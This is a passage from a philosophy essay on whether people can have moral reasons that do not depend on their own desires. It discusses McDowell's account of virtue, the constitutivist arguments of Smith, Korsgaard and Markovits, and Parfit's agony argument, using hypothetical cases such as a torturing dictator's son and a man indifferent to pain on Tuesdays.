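Williams could try to fit the example into his view. He wrote in 1979 that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. If a conversion can be part of sound deliberation, the finder may already have had an internal reason to return the wallet. Faulkner thinks that Williams should not have said this, because deliberation develops a person's way of thinking whereas conversion breaks with it. This reply would also seriously weaken Williams's position, because if any change of heart could count as deliberation, he could no longer say that the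 cruel husband has no reason to be kinder to his wife.

### How a virtuous person sees a situation

McDowell had already described what proper upbringing enables people to see. Foot argued in 1972 that moral rules, like rules of etiquette, give reasons only to people with suitable concerns. McDowell answered her in *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), which Bakhurst explains and defends in *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022). Bakhurst adds a point from D. Z. Phillips, that people can't resign from morality the way they can resign from a club whose rules they find tiresome.

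McDowell thinks that if I notice my words have embarrassed a friend, seeing his embarrassment as a reason to apologise can be enough to move me. I will then want to apologise because I see the reason. Most philosophers at the time, following Hume, thought that noticing his embarrassment couldn't move me unless I also had some desire, such as a wish to spare his feelings. McDowell applies his view to prudence too. If someone does something because it will probably make him happy later, we can credit him with a desire for future happiness, but only because he acted for that reason. The desire isn't something extra that gave the reason its force.

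It follows that two people can't understand a situation in exactly the same way if only one of them sees a reason to act. For McDowell, part of understanding a situation is that the right facts stand out as calling for a response. On this view, an honest and a dishonest finder could give the police identical descriptions of the wallet and still understand the situation differently. Similarly, a JoJo who could describe torture in perfect detail would not fully understand what he was looking at. He would be mistaken about his prisoners, and no further description of them would correct him.

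In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell considers how a virtuous person chooses between several things she cares about. Wallace gives the example of a driver who stops on her way home to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. Her concern for people in need seems to explain this. But if she were driving a badly injured friend to hospital, the same concern could still make her stop, and stopping would be wrong. To understand why she does right, we need to know why one concern moves her rather than another. McDowell says this depends on her whole conception of how to live, which shows in the facts that strike her as important. He doesn't think any set of rules could capture this conception.

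McDowell also thinks that a person who fully appreciates what virtue requires doesn't weigh it against reasons on the other side. The requirement *silences* those reasons, so they don't count as reasons at all. The man of honour would rather let any number of people die than apologise. A virtuous person in his place would see no reason to let them die, so he would not weigh their deaths against his honour.

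Some virtue ethicists find this implausible. They think a good person can lose something worth having by doing right, and that virtue requires only that he feel no temptation to do otherwise. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* defends McDowell in part, arguing that their criticism is at most half right. If doing right can involve a real loss, a good person may justifiably feel bad about it.

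Cadilha objects that many people who keep a lost wallet know perfectly well that they ought to return it. McDowell has to say that they don't see the situation quite as an honest person does, because desire for the money distorts how they see it. Cadilha replies that he then needs two accounts of how people are motivated. Virtuous people would act on a single state that is both a belief and a desire, while the rest of us would have separate beliefs and desires, so we could believe we ought to do something without wanting to. She finds this hard to accept. It also makes McDowell's claim very difficult to test, since he can say that anyone who fails to act didn't see the situation clearly.

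McDowell could give up this claim and still believe in external reasons. If people can see a reason without being moved by it, the finder may have a reason to return the wallet even if recognising that reason would not move him. McDowell would then need another explanation of how the reason could lead to action, perhaps a general readiness to do what one believes one has reason to do.

### Second nature

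McDowell uses the idea of *second nature*, meaning the abilities and dispositions that upbringing makes natural to a person, to argue that virtue is not a mysterious sixth sense. People have to learn to speak a language, but speaking it isn't supernatural, and he thinks the same is true of responding to reasons. He takes from Aristotle the idea that people form a character by practice under guidance. In *Mind and World* (1994), he writes that ethics involves "requirements of reason that are there whether we know it or not", and that practical wisdom opens our eyes to them.

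McDowell explains what reason adds to an animal's nature by imagining a wolf that acquires it. An ordinary wolf does what comes naturally to wolves, but a rational wolf could think of other things to do, step back from an impulse and ask whether it gave him a reason to act. So a good upbringing redirects a child's impulses and also lets the child question them.

Cadilha thinks this separates people too sharply from other animals. She points out that other primates also object to unequal treatment, which suggests that human ideas of fairness grew out of something older. Jay Bernstein objects that, on McDowell's account, children seem to go straight from chaos to the demands of reason. But McDowell can accept that moral thinking develops gradually from feelings we share with other animals, as long as people eventually become able to question those feelings.

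Charles Larmore's 2002 objection is harder to answer. He argued that second nature doesn't explain what reasons *are*, if they are there to be known. Teaching can explain how a child comes to understand French, but it would be odd to say French existed before anyone spoke it. McDowell thinks that once we understand how upbringing makes people responsive to reasons, there is no real question left about what reasons are.

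McDowell's comparison of values with danger offers a partial answer. As Wallace describes it, to call something dangerous is to say that it merits fear, not just that it frightens people, and we can explain why it merits fear by pointing to what it might do. In the same way, a prisoner's agony could merit horror from people who feel none, and we can understand this without thinking of reasons as strange objects. But the comparison doesn't explain what makes a response merited. Cadilha argues that for McDowell this depends on how people with the right sensitivity and training see the situation. If so, the finder's reason may be independent of his own motivations but not of everyone's, which falls short of full value realism.

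### Whether an unrecognisable reason can be someone's own

Williams replied in the same 1995 volume that what a person of practical wisdom would do need not be what an imperfect person has reason to do. A temperate guest can stay at a party and have one glass of wine, but a guest who knows that he never stops at one has good reason to leave.

McDowell's defenders can amend the test to ask what a wise person would think a particular man should do, given his weaknesses, rather than what she would do herself. She would tell the drinker to go home and JoJo to release his prisoners.

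This deals with the drinker, but not with Williams's more basic complaint that a claim about someone's reasons should be about that person, and not just about what a better person would approve of. Dean Lubin makes a similar objection to McDowell, which Wang Huaping tries to answer in *External Reasons and Ethical Life* (2023). Wang compares conversion to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit, a change in perception that happens below the level of deliberation. Wang says that Lubin wrongly treats the belief that one has a reason as the outcome of correct deliberation. But Wang's point concerns how JoJo might come to *believe* that he has a reason to stop, and Lubin could still ask what makes that belief true of him.

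A simpler answer is that the reason is JoJo's because he is holding the prisoners. Anyone who can end their pain has a reason to do so, and he can end it by giving an order. Williams would not accept this answer, because he thinks the reason must be connected to something JoJo cares about. But an externalist denies that any such connection is needed, so insisting on one assumes the point in dispute.

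JoJo can give the order, but perhaps not *for the right reason*. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2006), in *External Reasons*, describe McDowell as holding that people have reasons they lack the capacity to recognise and respond to, and that they would need a conversion to acquire that capacity. The man who mistakes petrol for gin also fails to recognise a reason, but he only needs to be told what is in the glass, whereas telling the finder whose wallet it is changes nothing. If having a reason requires being able to respond to it, the finder has no reason to return the wallet until he acquires that ability.

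McDowell can reply that this requirement applies only to blame. It may be unfair to blame someone for failing to respond to a reason he could never have recognised, just as nobody would blame you if flipping a light switch caused a freak accident, but it doesn't follow that he had no such reason. The reason could still be useful, because other people can act on what they know about it. Parents, for example, teach small children to be kind before the children can see why they should be. If McDowell is right, JoJo's father could also have had a reason to raise his son differently, even though nothing in the father's own motivational set favoured doing so.

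### Luck, disagreement and people outside the circle

On McDowell's view, whether people can see what they have reason to do depends heavily on who raised them. Cadilha objects that this makes moral insight a matter of luck, and Axel Honneth objects that it gives argument a very small role. As Honneth puts it, argument will not give moral sensibility to someone who lacked the right upbringing, just as it will not make someone closed to modern music enjoy twelve-tone works. Cadilha adds that, when they disagree with others, even people who had the right upbringing may only repeat what their tradition taught them.

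Luck alone is not a serious problem for McDowell. Whether a child goes to a school that teaches geometry is a matter of luck, but this doesn't make the theorems less true. However, a pupil who doubts a theorem can follow a proof, while JoJo can't follow anything comparable. McDowell allows people to criticise their own outlook, but only from inside it, like sailors repairing a boat at sea. He calls the wish for outside validation a fantasy.

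Wallace asks what kind of ability a virtuous person has. She must have more than flashes of insight, because we expect the driver to say why she should stop for the stranger on an ordinary evening but not on the way to hospital. Wallace suggests that McDowell's virtuous person is like a connoisseur of wine, who can explain what is good about a particular bottle even though no general rule picks out all good wines. A good wine just is one that connoisseurs find such reasons to approve of.

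The comparison with wine connoisseurs works only if the connoisseurs largely agree. If they constantly disagreed about which wines were good, we would doubt that their training had taught them to detect anything. Wallace thinks there is too much disagreement about virtue today for the comparison to hold. McDowell could say that agreement is needed only within smaller communities, each with its own trained judges. But then it is unclear why anyone outside a community should care about its judgements. Wallace concludes that to say an amoral person has an external reason, in McDowell's sense, is only to say that some community's standards favour the action.

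The dictator's court could be such a community. Its members might agree closely about which punishments suit a ruler's dignity and explain their verdicts case by case. By the court's standards, visitors who saw only cruelty would lack training. McDowell would say the courtiers are wrong, and few people would disagree, but the comparison with connoisseurs can't explain why they are wrong.

Wallace suggests keeping the trained judgement and adding general principles. He says McDowell wrongly pictures principles as something people apply mechanically. Someone who accepts a principle of helping others still needs judgement and imagination to work out what would help. A principle that anyone could understand might also reach people who are not virtuous. T. M. Scanlon, for example, appeals to a widespread desire to justify one's actions on grounds that others could not reasonably reject. That desire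 would give most people a reason to act morally, but perhaps not JoJo, who shows no sign of wanting to justify himself to his prisoners.

### Conversion and brainwashing

Conversion and brainwashing both work by means other than good arguments, and after either one a person may feel that he finally sees clearly. Suppose JoJo goes abroad and becomes horrified by torture, while a gentle man joins the dictator's court and comes to admire torture. Both might say that their eyes had been closed before.

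McDowell can rule out some crude cases, such as a drug that makes the finder hand in every wallet without knowing why. The drug would give him a better habit, but he would not have recognised a reason. Proper moral education leaves people able to say what matters in a situation and to recognise it in new and complicated cases. Non-rational methods can help produce this ability. Faulkner borrows an example from Alasdair MacIntyre, in which an adult pays a child in sweets to play chess. At first the child has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Later he may come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess requires, and then he has reasons to play well that have nothing to do with sweets.

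However, the court could educate its newcomer in much the same way. It could reward him for small cruelties until he began to take pride in them, and teach him to notice signs of disrespect that he would once have missed. He might then become very skilled at applying what he had learned. JoJo's upbringing was similar.

Brunero's complaint that brainwashing makes people insensitive to reasons seems to fit the gentle man, who has stopped responding to his victims' pain. But McDowell thinks virtue silences some considerations too, so losing sensitivity is bad only if the person ought to have kept it. McDowell therefore has to distinguish the two men by whether they now see things *correctly*. That could be a real difference even if neither man can detect it by asking himself how sure he feels. McDowell says that claiming to see correctly involves only confidence in part of an ethical outlook.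 He thinks ethical arguments can support such confidence, but the courtiers will also have arguments for their outlook.

### Whether a conversion can be rational

Faulkner defines conversion as a change to a new way of thinking that leads to some judgement the person could neither have seen to be true nor reached by reasoning while he still thought in the old way. In a full conversion, the person also doesn't choose the change, and afterwards his old outlook makes no sense to him. Faulkner's model is Saul, who persecuted the followers of Jesus until he was struck blind on the road to Damascus and then became one of them.

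Changes that lack one of the last two features are easier to justify. Astronomers who accepted Copernicus could still explain why the older theory had made successful predictions, so they shared a standard with their former selves. Someone who decides to have a first child can't know in advance how it will change what she cares about, but she can have good reasons for the decision. But Saul's old standards could not support his new beliefs, he shared no standard with his former self that could settle the matter, and he never decided to change. He could say afterwards that he had been blind, but only someone who already shared his new outlook would accept that as a justification.

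Wang is more optimistic. When you see a red triangle, you are entitled to believe it is there even if you can't offer an argument. He thinks someone who comes to see a reason has the same sort of entitlement, because his upbringing gave him the ability to see reasons and conversion only lets him use it. This might fit a decent man who became obsessed with a mistaken idea and then came to his senses. It doesn't fit JoJo, whose upbringing never gave him the ability. The newcomer at court could also claim the same entitlement for what he now sees.

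Faulkner does leave some room for reason before a conversion. You can't decide to fall asleep, but you can lie down in a dark room. Blaise Pascal similarly advised unbelievers to take part in religious practices in the hope that faith would follow. Faulkner thinks this can make sense for someone whose way of life is failing and who knows of another. His example is Plenty Coups, the chief who led the Crow when they moved to a reservation and could no longer live as warriors. The Crow had understood courage as bravery in battle. Guided by a dream about a bird that learns by listening, Plenty Coups came to see courage as listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands. He could not have reasoned from the old idea of courage to the new one, but he had good reason to look for a new one.

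The man of honour may not need a conversion. He already cares about human life, so if he came to think that honour was worth less than ten thousand lives, he could defend the change partly by appealing to something he already valued. JoJo is much closer to Faulkner's model, and his way of life is not failing him. He has no reason of his own to try living differently in the hope of being changed, and other people can only try to draw him in. They might blame him, or show him trust he has not earned, but Faulkner admits such methods don't always work. If JoJo changed, he would not have reasoned his way out of his old values, even if his new ones were correct.

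## Whether being rational commits everyone to some of the same values

On McDowell's view, JoJo could think clearly all his life and never see why he should release his prisoners. Michael Smith, Christine Korsgaard and Julia Markovits each argue that clear thinking would show him why. They agree with internalists that people's reasons must depend on their own point of view, but they think every rational point of view leads to some of the same values. If one of them is right, JoJo is mistaken by a standard he already accepts, and his critics don't have to claim to see something that only people with a good upbringing can see.

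### Smith's argument that ideal desires would converge

Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, restates an argument that he first published thirty years earlier. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reason to bring about what is desirable.
2. What is desirable is what people would want for its own sake if nothing in their beliefs and desires were open to reasoned criticism.
3. We can criticise people for being ignorant or mistaken about how to achieve their ends, for failing to imagine vividly what they want, and for having desires that don't form a general, coherent and unified set.
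4. Two people could escape all these criticisms and still want different things. What each wanted would then be arbitrary, because it would depend on where he or she happened to start.
5. Morality is not arbitrary in this way, so something is desirable only if *everyone* who escaped criticism would want it.
6. Everyone who escaped criticism would in fact want some of the same things.
7. Therefore some reasons bind everyone.

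The agreement has to include every possible person, not just everyone alive. Smith imagines a case in which all actual people want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Their agreement would be accidental, since people in some other possible world might all want something else. So his claim covers even Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who consistently wants other people to suffer as much as possible.

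Smith also takes a risk that Williams does not. If two people would never agree, Williams can say they have different reasons. On Smith's 1994 view, if ideal reasoners would not converge on anything, nothing is desirable and nobody has a normative reason to do anything.

Smith based his optimism on a link between desires and beliefs about what is desirable. Someone who believes that relieving suffering is desirable but has no desire to relieve it is incoherent, and one way to become coherent is to start wanting to. Moral arguments can change what people believe is desirable, so they can also change what people want. He expected such arguments to improve as religious thinking declined and people got better at thinking critically. In the end, ideal reasoners would have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and therefore the same desires.

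### Why different starting points might not lead to the same place

JoJo's case illustrates Joyce's objection that people's final desires depend on their initial ones. Suppose he usually feels nothing for his prisoners but once feels a pang of pity for an old man. He could make his desires coherent either by coming to pity all his prisoners or by getting rid of the pang. The second change would leave him just as coherent and require less adjustment, because it fits with nearly everything else he cares about. Making his desires more general needn't lead him to pity either, since "rulers may do as they like with their subjects" is a general principle.

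Smith now accepts that he had no good argument for convergence. He explains why with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason very well, and each examines the other's premises and rejects them for reasons he finds satisfactory. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe in duties based on principles that people could agree to. If ideal reasoners must converge, at least one of the two is not ideal, and Smith has to identify that philosopher's mistake.

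Smith can't fault him for starting from premises that would not lead to the truth about what is desirable. Smith had defined the desirable as what ideal reasoners would converge on, so he can't use facts about what is desirable to decide who is an ideal reasoner. In 1994 he tried to avoid this circularity by saying that poor reasoners show group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not explain what counted as either without assuming which conclusions were correct. He credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with identifying this problem and calls his original attempt to show that anything is desirable "a failure".

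People might still converge for a reason nobody has identified. But the argument no longer gives JoJo's critics grounds to expect that better thinking would change him.

### Korsgaard's argument from valuing anything to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's argument of 1996 doesn't depend on predicting where reflection would end. She tries to show that people commit themselves to valuing humanity as soon as they act for reasons. Her argument can be set out like this:

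1. Like McDowell's rational wolf, people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, people rely on a *practical identity*, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. A psychiatrist who values being one has a reason to keep her patients' secrets.
3. People can give up any particular identity of this kind, but they can't do without one altogether, because they would then have no reasons to act on.
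4. They need a practical identity because they are reflective animals, and this is what Korsgaard means by their humanity.
5. So people who treat any of their identities as a source of reasons must think it matters that they are human, and must therefore value their own humanity.
6. Other people are human in the same sense, so everyone must value their humanity too.

Korsgaard needs the later steps because the earlier ones don't settle what a person values. She says that people need some principle to act on, but that this principle could cover only their own interests, or only their family or nation. In a society that values honour, she notes, people identify themselves with their reputation in a small social world. This describes the man who would rather let thousands die than apologise, and his practical identity gives him reasons. Korsgaard therefore looks for an identity that underlies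 all the others and nobody can disown.

Korsgaard's readers have questioned whether the source of all value must itself be valuable. A monarch can make someone a knight without being a knight, and people might similarly make things valuable by caring about them without being valuable. Korsgaard could reply that a knighthood means nothing unless the monarch has the authority to confer it. But having the authority to confer value is not obviously the same as having value.

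### From my humanity to yours

Even if JoJo must value his own humanity, it is hard to see why he must value anyone else's. Consistency requires him to admit that a prisoner's humanity matters *to the prisoner* as his own matters to him, but he can admit this without sharing the prisoner's concern. Similarly, a chess player knows that her opponent has a reason to attack, but doesn't think this gives her a reason to help.

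Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough. She adds an argument based on Wittgenstein's claim that nobody could have a language that only they could understand. If a word referred to a sensation that only I could identify, any use that seemed right to me would be right, and there would be no such thing as using the word correctly. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, too, can guide us only if we can get them wrong, and that they are no more private than the meanings of words. For example, someone who calls your name in the street gives you a reason to stop. You can keep walking, but you will be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse.

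Korsgaard then imagines that a stranger is tormenting you and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it and think his tormentor ought to stop. If his own objection would give others a reason to stop, then your objection gives him one. He could escape this conclusion by replying that it would be terrible if it happened to him, but that his case is different because he is himself. She thinks nobody can really give this reply, because anyone who hears your question as speech rather than noise has already acknowledged that you are a person like him.

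This argument overstates what follows from understanding someone's reasons. JoJo understands every word of his prisoners' pleas, and he may enjoy them more because he does. Wittgenstein's argument could show that reasons must be intelligible to other people, but the chess players fully understand each other's reasons without acting on them. Korsgaard is right that most people find it hard to ignore someone who calls to them, but this could be only a fact about their psychology, and JoJo's upbringing may have made him an exception.

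Ben-Moshe, in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's reliance on public reasons. He offers a more qualified defence based on Adam Smith's moral philosophy, which gives sympathy a central place. Ben-Moshe defines my humanity as my awareness of my own perspective and of the reasons I have from within it, and he argues that if I value this in myself, I must value the same kind of awareness in you. A defence based on sentiment fits people who can enter into each other's feelings, but it needs an explanation of why it would also bind someone who has never done so.

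Korsgaard also doesn't claim that the value of humanity always outweighs everything else. She allows that people's other identities can still give them reasons that conflict with morality. The man of honour could therefore accept her whole argument, agree that all the people who will die matter, and still refuse to apologise. To show that he is wrong, she would need a further argument about how to rank the two identities.

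### Markovits's comparison with reasons for belief

In 2014, Markovits argued for internalism and then tried to show that it gives everyone moral reasons. She doesn't rely on Williams's claim that reasons must be able to motivate, because she thinks there are counterexamples to it. One of her arguments compares reasons for action with reasons for belief.

As Brunero explains it, Markovits thinks that what people have reason to believe depends mostly on what they already believe and on procedural rationality. She allows one exception, which is that an experience of redness gives someone a reason to believe that they are experiencing redness, whatever they believed before. She finds no similar exception for action, because no ends are so uncontroversial, and so hard to adopt by mistake, that nobody needs to justify caring about them. She concludes that reasons for action always depend on ends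 that people already have.

Brunero tests the comparison by imagining a physician who prescribes a drug to a patient with a severe allergy to it:

- *The negligent physician* doesn't ask about allergies or read the chart carefully. Nothing she already believes suggests that the drug will do harm, so on Markovits's account she has no reason to believe it will. Brunero thinks she had conclusive reason to believe it, because the evidence was available and she should have known better.
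- *The thorough physician* checks everything, but the patient has an extremely rare allergy that nobody could have expected. It seems odd to say that she had a reason to believe the drug would do harm, and nobody would blame her.
- *The uncaring physician* knows about the allergy and prescribes the drug anyway, because she has no desire that refusing would serve. We would certainly blame her.

According to Brunero, we are inclined to tie people's reasons for belief to their existing beliefs or evidence because we don't want to criticise someone like the thorough physician. But this gives us no motive for tying reasons for action to desires, since not caring doesn't excuse the uncaring physician. Markovits would say that rational deliberation would lead even the uncaring physician to refuse the prescription. Brunero answers that we would still blame her if deliberation would not lead her to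 refuse.

An internalist could reply that we blame the uncaring physician for being callous, not for ignoring a reason, much as Williams calls the husband cruel without saying he has a reason to change. But if blame doesn't depend on ignoring a reason, then perhaps someone can ignore a reason and still be blameless. The thorough physician's innocence would then not show that she had no reason to believe the drug was dangerous, and Markovits's comparison would lose much of its support.

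A reviewer of Markovits's book, *Moral Reason*, also doubts that belief and action differ in the way she claims. People agree widely about some ends, even if they don't agree on a reliable method of choosing them. We are justified in believing what people tell us without an uncontroversial theory of why testimony is trustworthy, so perhaps we can also be justified in feeling confident that some ends are good without a theory of how people recognise them.

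Markovits also argues for internalism on the grounds that it is dogmatic to tell people who disagree with us that they just can't see what matters. McDowell and the dictator's courtiers could say this to each other for ever. An internalist presumes that everyone's ends matter and gives up that presumption only after finding a mistake in someone's reasoning, which that person could also recognise. The reviewer replies that some claims about what matters are less controversial than claims about good reasoning. For example, hardly anyone denies that it is wrong to torture people for fun, and insisting on this to the few who do seems reasonable rather than arrogant.

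### Markovits's argument for the value of persons

Markovits then argues that internalism itself leads to morality. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, divides her reasoning into four steps:

1. Whatever people value after procedurally rational deliberation gives them reasons.
2. They must be able to explain why their valuing something has this effect.
3. They can't explain it adequately by saying that each person's values give reasons only to that person.
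4. The only coherent explanation is that their ends matter because they themselves matter. But other people matter in the same way, so the ends that other people rationally value must also give them reasons.

If I rationally value eating pomegranates, I have a reason to eat them, and if I rationally value playing Parcheesi, I have a reason to play it. Markovits thinks it is arbitrary to accept a long list of unrelated facts like these without asking what makes all the items on it matter. Sobel answers that her word "incoherent" can mean either untidy or contradictory, and that an unsystematic set of values might be untidy without containing a contradiction.

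Markovits also considers whether happiness could explain why everyone's ends matter. She objects with the example of a theoretical physicist who pursues knowledge even though it makes his life worse. If only happiness mattered, we would have to say that he was wrong to care so much about knowledge. Markovits thinks we should presume that other people are as good at choosing ends as we are, so she prefers to say that the physicist's ends matter because he does. But the reviewer of *Moral Reason* points out that a determined moral sceptic would reject this presumption, which is very close to the moral conclusion she hopes to reach.

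Sobel thinks the argument fails when Markovits tries to rule out reasons that apply only to the person whose values provide them. He defends *subjectivism*, the view that my rational values give me reasons and yours give you reasons. Markovits objects to someone who cares only about stamp collecting and dismisses everyone else's sense of what is valuable. Sobel agrees that this person would be dogmatic if he thought that his own values gave everyone reasons and other people's values gave nobody any. But a subjectivist applies the same rule to everyone, so the stamp collector can admit that a musician has reasons to practise without thinking that he has any reason to help her.

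Sobel distinguishes two principles that are easy to confuse. The first is that if my values give me a reason, anyone in a relevantly similar position would have a similar reason. The second is that my values give everyone a reason, whatever *they* value. Subjectivists accept the first, but Markovits needs the second, which doesn't follow from it. She suspects that she can recognise a parent's reason to help his child only if she thinks it is good, from everyone's point of view, that parents help their children. Sobel finds no argument that would force a rational person to agree.

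Sobel also worries about the argument's starting point. Markovits may be able to persuade most readers of internalism by appealing to beliefs they already hold, but to show that immorality is irrational, she would need premises that no coherent person could reject. Sobel reports that she accepted in conversation that her case for internalism doesn't meet this standard, though she thinks her later arguments don't need it.

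### Declining to be an agent

Korsgaard looks for values that people commit themselves to just by acting. Philosophers call this strategy *constitutivism*, because it tries to derive norms from what constitutes agency. Smith now uses a similar strategy instead of his old argument for convergence.

Smith borrows from Judith Jarvis Thomson the idea that some kinds of thing have their own standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that lives off its host well. Agents use their beliefs to satisfy their desires, and Smith thinks the best agents are those who do what they have most reason to do in the widest range of circumstances, without depending on luck. Such agents must not sabotage their own future plans, so they need to care about their future abilities and desires. Because other people could also interfere with them, Smith argues that an ideal agent's success is most secure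 if all agents want everyone to be able to pursue their desires and want not to interfere with anyone else. He concludes that people who lack these two desires are open to criticism.

A dictator would reply that his guards already protect him from interference. Smith responds that such security is fragile, because the dictator would be in trouble if he lost power. This gives the dictator a reason to want other people not to interfere with him, but it is less clear why it should give him a reason not to interfere with them. Smith treats concern for one's own future and concern for other people as parts of the same ideal, whereas Sobel argues that they differ in an important way. People exist over time, so it is not arbitrary to think that their reasons depend on what they will value later as well as what they value now, but a stranger's desires have no such connection to them.

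In 2006 David Enoch objected to the whole strategy. Suppose a constitutivist tells someone that he can't be an agent unless he has a certain aim, and the person replies that he is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. The constitutivist can refuse to call him an agent but hasn't told him why he should want to be one. Similarly, you can't play chess without following its rules, but if you prefer a slightly different game, the rules of chess give you no reason to play chess instead.

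Constitutivists usually answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. A person who decides to stop being an agent is making a decision, which only agents can do. Even someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already acting as one.

Enoch is not satisfied, because people can be unable to leave a game without having any reason to play it well. If guards forced a prisoner to play chess every day for the rest of his life, he wouldn't necessarily have a reason to try for checkmate. Without stepping outside agency, an agent can also ask whether an aim he can't get rid of is worth having, just as someone with an incurable craving can ask this about what he craves.

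*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that constitutivists can go further and concede that there may be no reason to be an agent, because the nature of agency could still give agents reasons to act. Parenthood makes this plausible, since a man who became a father by accident and for no good reason still has reasons to feed his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that the objection is weaker than many people suppose, and that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's norms comes from.

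So Enoch has not shown that constitutivism must fail, but his question becomes pressing when constitutivists try to derive concern for others from agency. JoJo makes plans, gives orders and pursues goals for years, so in the ordinary sense he is an agent. If agency requires no more than this, he can meet its standards while torturing people. A constitutivist could define agency to include concern for others, but then JoJo could accept that he isn't an agent in that sense, and the constitutivist would have to give him a reason to become one.

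### What each argument would show about JoJo

If Smith's 1994 argument worked, JoJo's cruelty would depend on ignorance, poor imagination or desires that don't fit together. An ideal version of him would want what every other ideal reasoner wants, presumably including the prisoners' release. If Smith's newer argument worked, JoJo would instead be defective as an agent, in the way that a parasite that can't feed is a defective parasite. He would also have reason to help other people become able to pursue their own ends, as well as to free the prisoners.

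If Korsgaard's argument is sound, JoJo is inconsistent whenever he acts. His pride in being a ruler's son would commit him to valuing the humanity he shares with his prisoners. Foot would then be wrong to say that a villain can be consistent. Each time a prisoner begged him to stop, JoJo would have a reason to stop that he could not get rid of by ignoring it.

If Markovits's argument succeeds, JoJo can't explain why his own ends matter without admitting that his prisoners' ends matter too. His mistake would lie in his reasoning, so Markovits would not have to claim any moral insight that he lacks. She also would not have to say that all his values are wrong. His love for his father could still give him reasons if it survived rational deliberation, but he could no longer dismiss his prisoners' love for their own families.

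## Whether consistent and informed values can still be wrong

If none of these arguments works, someone could reason flawlessly, know every relevant fact and still care about the wrong things. Philosophers have explored whether such a person would be mistaken by inventing characters whose values are coherent but very strange, two of whom come up often.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

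Gibbard's Caligula, named after the Roman emperor notorious for cruelty, has the single aim of making other people suffer as much as possible. We can suppose that he bears his victims no grudge and doesn't think they deserve to suffer. He knows exactly how they feel, plans well, and will pass up a small cruelty today to commit a greater one next month. Thinking harder might change JoJo, but Gibbard stipulates that Caligula's values are already fully coherent, so a critic has no contradiction to point out.

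The other case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. As Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* (2021), the man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He doesn't think Tuesday's pain will hurt less. He knows he will regret his choice, but he doesn't care about that either. Parfit concludes that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational".

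The Tuesday man is a useful test because he harms only himself. Foot could call Caligula a villain without saying he was mistaken, but nobody would call the Tuesday man one. So if something is wrong with him, it seems to be that he is mistaken about what is worth caring about.

Smith thinks the man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is arbitrary, since he wants to avoid pain on every other day and Tuesday's pain feels just the same. His only mistake, then, may be inconsistency. But as Chappell points out, he could remove the inconsistency by ceasing to care about future agony on *any* day, and he would be even worse off. Parfit adds that we can call the distinction arbitrary only because the day of the week gives nobody a reason to care less about pain, whereas the amount of pain does give people a reason to care. On Parfit's view, the complaint about consistency already relies on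 a claim about what matters.

### Parfit's agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit uses people who don't care about future agony to argue against subjectivism. He takes subjectivists to believe that people's reasons depend on what they want now, or on what they would want now after informed deliberation. His argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
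2. Someone could have no present desire to avoid future agony, even after ideal deliberation.
3. If subjectivism is true, that person has no reason now to avoid future agony.
4. Therefore subjectivism is false.

Subjectivists might reply that agony is by definition something the sufferer wants to stop. But the person may not have that desire until the agony begins. This kind of indifference is not purely imaginary. In *St. Petersburg covers, the agony argument, and Notes from Underground*, Edward (2022) quotes Parfit's remark that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near.

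Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why this argument is more threatening to subjectivism than the usual complaint that it gives some people no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept this consequence, but it is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

Sobel agrees that everyone has such a reason, but thinks subjectivists can explain it. He proposes the Reasons Transfer Principle, which is roughly that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. The Tuesday man will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, so he will have a reason to avoid it then, and therefore he has a reason now to choose Wednesday. The principle requires people only to take account of what they will care about later, without prescribing what they should care about.

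Parfit might say that someone who accepts this principle is no longer a subjectivist, because it gives people reasons that don't depend on their present desires. Sobel replies that subjectivists could give up the name without losing much, because their theory would still derive every reason from concerns that people have no reason to have.

Chappell thinks this reply misses part of Parfit's point. People seem to have a reason to *want* to avoid agony, as well as a reason to avoid it. If desires provide reasons just because people have them, then a future desire to be in agony without enjoying it, or to count blades of grass like a robot, would provide as strong a reason as an equally strong desire to avoid agony. Most people think the desire to avoid agony makes sense in a way that those desires don't.

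Edward imagines a different reply from the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who might say that people are rebels by nature and would find it agony to follow reasons that hold regardless of their desires. This could be true of some people, but it would only give them another agony to avoid, so it doesn't count against the first premise.

Caligula could accept the whole agony argument, but neither it nor Sobel's principle would give him a reason to stop, because the pain he causes is other people's. Parfit could extend the argument, as Chappell reports, with a point from his own earlier attack on egoism. If we ask why a pain next year should matter to someone now, a natural answer is that it will feel just as bad then. But a pain also feels just as bad whoever has it, so anyone who gives this answer has no obvious grounds for ignoring other people's pain. A subjectivist can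 answer instead that next year's pain matters to someone because *they* will mind it. Caligula can then care about his own future without caring about his victims, so to show that he is mistaken, Parfit has to claim directly that their suffering matters.

### What realists say these people get wrong

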